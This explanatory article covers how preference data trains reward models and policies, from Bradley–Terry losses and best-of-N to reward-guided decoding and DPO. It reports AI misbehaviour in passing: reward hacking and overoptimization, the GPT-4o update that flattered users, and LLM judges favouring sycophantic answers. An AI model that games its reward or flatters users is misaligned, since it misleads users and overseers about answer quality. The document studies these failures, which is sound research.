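# Whether alignment fine-tuning should update the reward model, the policy, or both

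## The two models that preference data can train

In alignment fine-tuning, developers adjust an already capable large language model so that its answers suit its users. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. Much of alignment fine-tuning relies on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score.

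These comparisons can train a separate model that scores answers, the language model that writes them, or both. The choice affects how many labels a developer must collect, how much memory and computing the training takes, and how the training can fail.

### One preference pair, two destinations

The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference pair in which a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests a polite acknowledgment and a reasonable explanation. The rejected answer begins, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." The label on the pair records only that the polite answer was preferred.

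That information can be used to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict human preference. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces the score. Training on the pair raises the polite answer's score relative to the curt one's. The student sees no change until someone uses the scores, because a reward model doesn't write answers.

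The preference pair can also train the policy directly. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the language model that writes the answers, viewed as a probability distribution. For a prompt x, the policy π assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each given x and the tokens before it. Training on the pair makes the polite answer more probable relative to the curt one, without a separate model to score them.

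A trained reward model can grade any number of answers that no person has read. Whether those grades deserve trust depends partly on where the training answers came from. Answers sampled from the current policy are on-policy data, while answers from an earlier version, another model or a human writer are off-policy. Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly. Benchmarks measure accuracy on existing answers, but during reinforcement learning the reward model grades only what the policy currently writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that good benchmark accuracy can therefore mislead if the two kinds of text differ much. A policy that learns directly from old pairs faces a related difficulty, which Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists among the likely reasons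 why direct methods perform worse than those that sample fresh answers.

### From a label to a loss

Turning labels into a training signal requires an assumption that links scores to choices. The predominant one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

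The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In practice this means minimizing the following quantity, averaged over all pairs, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is about 0.69 when the reward model scores both answers equally, about 0.13 when it scores the winner two points higher, and about 2.13 when it scores the winner two points lower. The gradient shrinks as the winner's lead grows, so the pairs that the reward model still ranks wrongly have the largest effect on training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and a single score such as 3.1 can't be interpreted by itself.

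Real preferences may not satisfy the assumption. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three annotators, each perfectly consistent, who rank three answers from best to worst as 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 1, 2, 3. When their votes are pooled, answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1, each by two votes to one, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such a case, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. For the cycle above, with all pairs equally common, the closest fit gives the three answers identical scores, so it predicts even odds for every pair and loses the two-to-one majorities. Collecting more pairs does not fix this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden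 groups of annotators with different tastes, and that doing so takes rankings of three or more answers. Skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem either, because the standard loss for direct training, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts log-probability ratios into the same Bradley–Terry formula.

### What the policy should maximize

Given a reward model, the obvious aim for the policy is a high average score. But the reward model only approximates human judgment, from limited data, and a policy that chases the score alone can drift toward answers that score well for bad reasons. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, called the reference model (generally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it), and to charge the policy for moving away from it. The policy then maximizes:

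expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from the policy. It equals zero only when the policy and the reference model are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. π_best is the optimum because folding the reward into the logarithm inside the KL term turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_best. The policy cannot affect the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_best. Lambert works through the algebra line by line.

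Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column adds up to about 2.79, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a person would prefer the third answer to the first with probability 0.88. The best policy still writes the first answer 18 percent of the time because the reference model gives it a high probability. Always writing the third answer would raise the expected reward from 1.35 to 2, but it would also raise the KL divergence from 0.32 to 1.61. The objective would fall from 1.03 to 0.39, below the reference model's 0.70. The best policy depends strongly on β. It writes the third answer more than 99.9 percent of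 the time when β is 0.1, but only 23 percent of the time when β is 10.

The formula can also be reversed to recover all the reward differences from the best policy, and direct training uses this property. The logarithm of the ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference probability is about 0.97 for the third answer and −1.03 for the first. The difference is 2, exactly the gap between their rewards.

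No one can do this calculation for a real language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 different answers of 100 tokens each. Every practical method therefore avoids computing the sum in full.

### The four choices

| Choice | Weights that change | When human labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | The reward model's; the policy stays frozen | Before use, to fit the reward model |
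| Policy only | The policy's | During policy training, as part of the policy's own loss |
| Reward model, then policy | The reward model's first; then the policy's, while the reward model stays frozen | In the first stage only; the second needs prompts but no labels |
| Both, repeatedly | Both, in turns or in the same loop | At the start and, in many versions, again each round on the latest policy's answers |

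A developer who trains only a reward model can improve the output by having the frozen policy generate several answers and giving the user the one with the highest score. Training only the policy is the simplest option, since it requires no reward model and, in its basic form, no sampling of new answers. Training a reward model first and then using it to train the policy is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

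The table does not cover every method that repeatedly updates both models, and some of these methods need no preference labels. Zeng and colleagues describe one that starts from expert-written answers. The reward model learns to score the expert's answer above the policy's current one, the policy trains against the new scores, and the cycle repeats.

All four choices can suffer from overoptimization, also called reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may score length itself, and the policy will then make answers longer than is useful. They also measured how the problem worsens with more optimization. Later work found the same pattern in direct training,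 where the score is implicit in the policy.

### How to tell whether it worked

The usual measure of a fine-tuned policy is its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to another model's. If human choices followed the rewards in the three-answer example exactly, the best policy would beat the reference model about 63 percent of the time.

Human judges are the most direct source of win rates. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses these votes to argue that human standards rise over time. If so, votes from different years reflect different standards. The site's leaderboard assumes that one Bradley–Terry score per model can account for the votes, but *Similar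 Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the votes violate this assumption.

Individual votes are noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same side in only 68 percent of 75 cases. Agreement was 73.9 percent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better." The sample is small, but it suggests that many labels reflect near indifference.

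Who labels the data also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on a dataset of 10,461 answer pairs from six models. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs but produced the same ranking of the six models. This is reassuring for coarse rankings but much less so for training, which uses the labels one pair at a time. The rankings also matched partly because there were so few models. By the paper's estimate, the same amount of disagreement would reorder a ten-model leaderboard with probability 0.86.

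A deeper problem is that people can approve of worse answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people talk with versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had been given different instructions. A version told to put accuracy above agreement scored 81.9 percent on factual questions while a simulated user pressed for wrong answers, compared with 59.6 percent for the model without special instructions. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. The experiment involved no preference training and used ratings rather than side-by-side votes, so it shows only that approval and accuracy can diverge.

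They diverged in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Trials with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI launched the update although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company began rolling it back three days later.

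The evidence so far does not justify blaming preference data for flattery in general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the largest margins were often where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it, and preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons.

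Because human votes are slow and expensive to collect, many experiments use another language model as the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested ten such judges. The best matched 74 percent of human verdicts on a sample of 1,997 Chatbot Arena comparisons. No judge could come near 100 percent, because the voters themselves might not repeat their votes. The judges also made errors unrelated to human noise. One strong judge changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and padding an answer with innocuous text still swayed the stronger judges. Polling one judge several times helped little, since it mostly repeated its mistakes.

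Language-model judges also have biases that people do not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that these judges favored sycophantic answers about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for humans. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges tend to favor answers from their own model family. A policy trained on one model's labels and graded by another model from the same family may therefore win more often than it would with human judges.

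The third measure, the gold reward model, exists only in experiments. A large reward model labels the pairs in place of a human. The researcher trains a smaller reward model on those labels, then optimizes against the smaller model and treats the large model's score as the truth. Gao and colleagues introduced this setup to study overoptimization, using a gold model of 6 billion parameters and smaller models of 3 million to 3 billion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs for models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, more than a million in all, which would be impractical with human raters.

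A gold model is convenient, but it gives the same answer every time, so researchers have to add human-like inconsistency themselves. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6 percent of them flipped. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a small one can track a large one more closely than it would track people. In these experiments, the gold score is the goal, so they can't detect the gap between the label and what the person wanted when a labeler picks an answer that merely looks right.

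## Updating only the reward model and leaving the language model frozen

The least intrusive way to use preference data is to train a reward model and leave the policy's weights unchanged. When a user sends a prompt, the reward model either chooses among finished answers or steers an answer as the policy generates it. This suits companies that rent a language model through an API, an interface that returns text but gives no access to the weights.

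### Best-of-N

The most common method is best-of-N, in which the policy generates N independent answers to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest.

The policy stays the same, but the distribution of answers that reach the user changes. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out the new distribution. Let F(y) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two different answers have equal scores, then:

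P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The first term is the chance that none of the N samples beats y. Subtracting the second removes the cases in which every sample falls short of y. For the earlier example with three possible answers, the formula gives:

| | Reference model | Best of 4 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (reward 0) | 0.50 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| Second answer (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.35 | almost 0 |
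| Third answer (reward 2) | 0.20 | 0.59 | almost 1 |
| Expected reward | 0.70 | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.56 | 1.61 |
| log N − (N−1)/N | 0 | 0.64 | 3.17 |

Beirami and colleagues prove that the expression in the last row is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N, although many papers had treated it as exact. The bound is accurate when every individual answer is improbable, as is usual for long texts, because the N samples then rarely repeat. It can be far too high when there are few possible answers. For example, if a model chooses between two equally likely answers, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69), but the expression keeps growing with N.

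The bound grows slowly, by only about 2.5 from 4 samples to 64, which helps explain why best-of-N performs well for such a simple method. In the example, best-of-4 reaches an expected reward of 1.53, and no policy with a KL divergence of 0.56 can exceed 1.55. Beirami and colleagues also cite several experiments in which best-of-N gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning.

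They also show that best-of-N can beat the reference model at most N/(N+1) of the time. The reference model's answer is in effect one more sample, so each of the N+1 answers is equally likely to be the best, and the reference answer is best with probability 1/(N+1). The ceiling is 80 percent for N = 4 and 98.5 percent for N = 64. These figures assume that the reward model is also the judge. People who disagree with its ranking will prefer the chosen answer less often.

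### The limit set by the frozen model

Best-of-N cannot return an answer that the policy never generates. If the policy generates a good answer 1 percent of the time, the chance that 64 samples include at least one is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47 percent. In more than half of cases, even a perfect reward model would have no good answer to choose.

According to *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026), if a good answer has probability γ, then (1/γ) × log(1/ε) samples are enough to include one with probability at least 1 − ε. For a 95 percent chance of success, that is about 300 samples when γ is 1 percent and about 3,000 when γ is 0.1 percent.

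The reward model must still recognize the good answer once the policy has written it. Hanneke and colleagues study when labels can teach this, in a simplified setting where every answer is either good or bad. The learner sees prompts with several answers from the frozen policy and learns which ones are good. Whether it can succeed depends on how flexible the set of candidate reward functions is. Learning fails if, for every number n, there are n answer pairs for which each possible pattern of winners is matched by some function in the set, because labels on some of those pairs then reveal nothing about the others. If there is a largest such n, learning succeeds with finitely many labels. Their procedure trains a model to compare two answers and then runs a tournament among the samples. The result assumes that the true reward function is in the set, which nobody can guarantee for human preferences.

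### Steering the answer token by token

Best-of-N throws away every answer except one, and the reward model has no influence until the answers are complete. Reward-guided decoding brings it in at each step. The frozen policy proposes its k most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the text so far with each candidate added, and each token v receives a combined score:

log π_ref(v | x, text so far) + r(x, text so far + v) / β

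The program turns these scores into probabilities, samples a token, adds it to the answer and repeats. This applies the formula for the best policy one token at a time, so the intractable sum Z(x) becomes a sum over k tokens.

The difficulty is that the reward model must now score unfinished text. To reproduce the best policy exactly, its score for a prefix (the beginning of an answer) would have to be:

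β × log of the average of exp(r(x, y)/β), over the complete answers y that the frozen policy would write from that prefix

In an example with β = 1, two first tokens are equally likely. Every answer that starts with the first token has a reward of 1, while answers that start with the second have a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average reward is 1 in both cases, but the ideal scores are 1 and 1.43, and the best policy picks the second token 61 percent of the time. The second token is worth more because the policy can still favor the answers with a reward of 2 at later steps.

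Ordinary reward-model training does not teach the model to score unfinished text. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only complete answers, and *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can minimize this loss while giving prefixes any values at all. In the paper's extreme example, the reward model gives 0 to every unfinished text and the correct reward only at the last token. Guided decoding would then behave exactly like the frozen policy until the final token, when it can no longer change the earlier text.

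Real reward models are usually less extreme than the proof allows, because they generalize from complete texts to partial ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared partial and final scores on 50 prompts and found that the correlation rose steadily as the answer grew. Some of that rise is automatic, since a nearly complete answer is almost the same text as the final one. The scores are least reliable for the early tokens, where steering could matter most. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) therefore scores longer segments, ending each one where the policy's uncertainty about the next token is high. An ordinary reward model scored such segments almost as accurately as complete answers. Best-of-N can also be applied to each segment in turn, which, according to Beirami and colleagues, gives similar trade-offs with about a tenth as many samples.

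Another remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), an early example, trained a small GPT-2 model to predict the final reward from every prefix of a text. Rashid and colleagues instead cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length, for every possible length, and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair of prefixes, treating the one from the preferred answer as the winner. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores determines the probability that the full answer starting with the first prefix is preferred.

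That label is often wrong for a particular prefix. A losing answer may open well and go wrong only in its last sentence, but training labels the opening as losing too. More data would average this out if many answers shared the same opening, but *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) notes that preference datasets usually contain only one or a few continuations of each prefix. The averages also describe the answers in the dataset, while steering changes how the answer will continue. Even so, on three datasets, Rashid and colleagues' method beat earlier forms of guided decoding and roughly matched policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. Their method has to call the reward model for every candidate token, which makes each answer slow to produce.

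### When more samples make answers worse

A larger N raises the chance that the policy writes a good answer, but also the chance that the reward model overrates a bad one. Researchers call this inference-time reward hacking, which is overoptimization without any policy training.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze this trade-off. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on answers from the frozen policy. Let C measure how badly the frozen policy covers the answers of a better policy used for comparison. C is the average, over the better policy's answers, of its probability for an answer divided by the frozen policy's. If the frozen policy writes the ideal answer 20 percent of the time, and the better policy always writes it, C is 5. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall in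 true reward is at most about:

C/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks with more samples because they are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because they are also more likely to include rare answers, on which the reward model may be badly wrong even if it is accurate on average. With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the expression is 0.35 at N = 16, 0.15 at N = 100 and 0.32 at N = 1,024.

Best-of-N has only one setting, N, to control both effects. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even the best choice of N leaves an error proportional to ε^(2/3). An ideal method could achieve an error proportional to ε, which is smaller when ε is small. In the example, the ideal method's error would be about 0.02 instead of 0.15.

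They also present a method that achieves this. It sets a score threshold, is designed never to select an answer below that threshold, and favors answers above it in proportion to how far they exceed it. A separate setting controls how much weight high scores get, so drawing more samples no longer means relying more on the reward model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy did not decline.

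### Whether best-of-N is optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favorably. They note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the more complicated method in the experiments of the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote. They also prove that, with the right N, best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the goal is a high win rate.

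The two results are compatible because one concerns win rate, while Huang and colleagues measure average true reward. Their worst cases involve rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose that ordinary answers have rewards between 0 and 1, and one rare answer has a reward of 100. A method that returns the rare answer one percentage point more often gains about 1 in average reward, as much as the gap between the worst and best ordinary answers. Its win rate rises by at most one percentage point, because a win counts the same whatever the margin. The cases where best-of-N does badly on average reward therefore hardly affect its win rate.

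Sriraman and Block also measure the reward model's error by the share of answer pairs it ranks incorrectly, instead of the squared error in its scores. This suits best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-N selects. The ranking measure also fits how developers train reward models, since preference pairs give no information about the true size of a reward except through the Bradley–Terry assumption.

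Win rate is the better guide for a chatbot that people compare with its rivals. It is a poor guide where a few answers matter far more than the rest, because a dangerous medical answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as a single loss.

Neither paper shows that a very large N is safe. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss in win rate also contains a term that grows with N. They propose returning a random answer from the top share of the samples instead of the single best one. If the developer chooses the top sixteenth, the answer comes from the best 4 of 64 samples, or the best 100 of 1,600. Drawing more samples then identifies the top sixteenth more precisely without pushing the choice toward ever more extreme scores. The developer still has to decide how large the share should be, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the standard where a decline at large N is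 not a concern.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Best-of-N ranks answers by a single score, which cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Their method, Best-of-Nash, draws N answers and compares every pair. It then computes a Nash equilibrium, here a set of probabilities for choosing among the answers such that no single answer would beat a random choice made with those probabilities more than half the time. If one answer beats all the others, the method always returns it. For three answers in a symmetrical cycle, it returns each a third of the time.

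Tests of the method used 100 prompts from each of three datasets, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the frozen policy and another 8-billion-parameter model for the comparisons. A language-model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each output with the dataset's reference answer in both orders. It recorded a win only if both verdicts agreed, and a draw counted as half a win.

| Dataset | One sample | Best-of-Nash, N = 64 |
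|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

On TLDR, the win rate rose steadily with N and came close to that of the same policy trained with DPO. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a direct comparison on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback is unfair because the DPO model had trained on both datasets. But if the DPO model saw no summarization preferences in training, the TLDR result shows only that selection can nearly match a policy trained for something else.

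In a further experiment, both approaches used the same preference model. The policy had 0.6 billion parameters and a win rate of 34.2 percent on HelpSteer2. Fine-tuning it for one pass through the data raised this to 41.5 percent, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5 percent without any training. This is better evidence for leaving the policy frozen, although it covers only one small model and one short training run, and Best-of-Nash had the advantage of 64 attempts at each prompt.

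Most of the benefit seems to come from selecting among many answers, with the equilibrium adding little. On TLDR, choosing the answer with the highest average chance of beating the others gave a win rate of 72.5 percent, against 73.5 percent for Best-of-Nash. One answer beat all the others in 73.8 percent of the sets of 64 that Hosseini and colleagues checked, so those sets had no cycle at the top. In a test on HelpSteer2 with 128 samples, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model on the same data. Ordinary best-of-N reached 64 percent and Best-of-Nash 68 percent, up from 47 percent for a random sample. With around 100 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of four or five points, so the gap between the two methods is uncertain.

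### Choosing N

The reward model's score can't be used to decide when to stop drawing samples, because the highest score almost always rises as more are drawn. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this on GSM8K with three small language models and 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems. With one of the reward models tested, the score kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell.

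Finding the N at which true quality peaks requires some measure of that quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the average true reward has at most one peak as N increases. Its procedure, HedgeTune, searches for the point where further optimization stops helping. As Schweisthal and colleagues note, HedgeTune requires the true reward of every sampled answer, which is expensive when people have to supply it.

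Their own method needs a known outcome, such as a user's rating, for only one answer per prompt. It estimates how well best-of-N would have done by giving more weight to the logged answers that best-of-N would return more often. If a logged answer outscores a share F of the policy's other answers, its weight is about N × F^(N−1). For N = 8, an answer in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.06, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 7.5. The method finds F by sampling more answers and scoring them, so it doesn't need text probabilities, which many APIs don't provide. It combines the weighted outcomes with a separate model's predictions of quality, and the estimate remains reliable in large samples even if those predictions are wrong.

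The developer can then choose the N with the highest estimated quality, a rule called Value Maximization. Under a more cautious rule, Safe Improvement, the developer calculates a lower confidence limit on the gain over a single sample for each N, then picks the N with the highest limit, or uses one sample if no limit is above zero. In a GSM8K test where a weak reward model could easily lead to bad selections, always using 256 samples often gave worse results than using one. Both rules did much better, and Safe Improvement led to fewer harmful choices.

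The estimates become less precise as N grows. At N = 256, about 99 percent of the weight falls on the top 2 percent of answers, and few logged answers rank that high. The method also chooses one N for all prompts, although the best N may differ between easy and hard questions.

### Swapping the reward model

Keeping the two models separate lets a developer replace the reward model without retraining the policy. Rashid and colleagues point out that one reward model can guide several language models, and that developers can combine reward models. DPO, by contrast, requires fine-tuning each language model separately. A company could keep one frozen policy and give each customer, or each group of users with similar tastes, a different reward model. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that uses drivers' feedback to improve an in-car assistant supplied by another company.

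Hosseini and colleagues found that replacing the 8-billion-parameter preference model with one of 0.4 billion made little difference on TLDR, which suggests that a personalized model could be small. Replacing the frozen policy had a larger effect, and a 2-billion-parameter policy did clearly worse than the two larger ones they tested.

A reward model trained on one policy's answers may be less accurate on another's, so each new pairing needs testing. Guided decoding also needs access to the policy's next-token probabilities, while best-of-N needs only its text. No reward model can give users a style or skill that the frozen policy almost never shows, because making such answers more likely requires training the policy.

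## Training the policy directly on preferences

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the standard way to train the policy directly on preference pairs. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best policy:

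π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Two-stage training goes from a reward to a policy. DPO goes the other way and treats any policy as the best policy for some reward. The obstacle is the intractable Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

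r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_best(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_best(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The last step is to put this difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown best policy:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The three-answer example confirms the algebra. With β = 1, Z is 2.79 and its logarithm is 1.03.

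| Answer | Log-ratio of best policy to reference | Log-ratio + log Z | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | −0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.97 | 2 | 2 |

The gap between the third answer and the first is 2 whether or not log Z is added, so the loss doesn't need Z.

For each pair, the training program runs the policy and the reference model on both answers and adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. The loss requires only the resulting four numbers. The reference model's two numbers never change, so the program can compute them once and store them. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69.

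### What each training step does

Let r̂(x, y) stand for β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the implicit reward. Each step moves the policy's weights in this direction:

β × σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

The bracketed term raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, and the factor in front sets how strongly. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training. It rises to 0.88 for a pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly by 2 points and falls to 0.12 for one that it ranks correctly by 2 points. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy's text could degenerate when they left this factor out.

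The factor also makes training settle at the best policy when people's choices vary. In the example, people prefer the third answer to the first 88 percent of the time. At the best policy, each of those labels pushes toward the third answer with strength 0.12, and each of the other 12 percent pushes toward the first with strength 0.88, so the total effects cancel. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that a step raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the policy implies, and lowers it otherwise.

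### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

During DPO training, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers often fall together. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability, while the loss keeps improving, likelihood displacement. The loss permits this because it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose that the only labeled pair has the third answer beating the first:

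| | Reference model | Best policy | A displaced policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (rejected) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Second answer (not in the pair) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Third answer (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Implicit reward gap, third minus first | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The displaced policy gives the preferred answer a lower probability than the reference model does, yet its loss on this pair is as low as the best policy's. Most of the probability has moved to an answer that is not in any preference comparison.

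It may seem odd that training would arrive there, since every step pushes the preferred answer up. In a toy model with a separate adjustable score for each answer, a step on this pair would indeed always raise the preferred answer. In a language model, all answers share the same weights, so pushing one answer down can drag another with it. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. For a small step, the change in the preferred answer's log-probability is proportional to:

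‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

A small DPO update lowers the probability of the preferred answer when the rejected answer's gradient points in much the same direction as the preferred answer's and is larger. This is likely when the two answers are similar, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) names similarity within pairs as an important cause of the drop, which is known as likelihood displacement. The paper also found displacement on test prompts.

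The harm from displacement depends on which answers gain the probability that the preferred answer loses. *Unintentional Unalignment* describes displacement as benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, but says it can be catastrophic if they mean the opposite. Catastrophic displacement occurred even in experiments with a single training prompt and one-token answers, so it does not require complicated data. Lambert nevertheless writes that the practical effect of displacement is not well known. The exact wording of a long preferred answer has a tiny probability to begin with, and losing some of it to good paraphrases would not harm a user.

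### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Many variants of DPO change one of its assumptions. Identity preference optimization (IPO), for example, drops the Bradley–Terry link between rewards and choices. Most datasets label each pair only once, so no opposing label offsets the recorded preference, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. IPO instead uses a squared loss that is lowest when the gap between the two answers' log-ratios is 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. Widening the gap beyond that raises the loss again.

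Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single answers marked good or bad, rather than on pairs. Its loss is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. SimPO drops the reference model. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and training aims for the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other's by a set margin. Averaging stops length from adding to the reward. Lambert judges that the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

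### The reward model inside the policy

DPO fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to preference pairs, as two-stage training does, but requires the reward to take the form β log(π/π_ref), where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. Training the reward model therefore also trains the policy, hence the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". After training, a new answer can be scored by running both the policy and the reference model on it.

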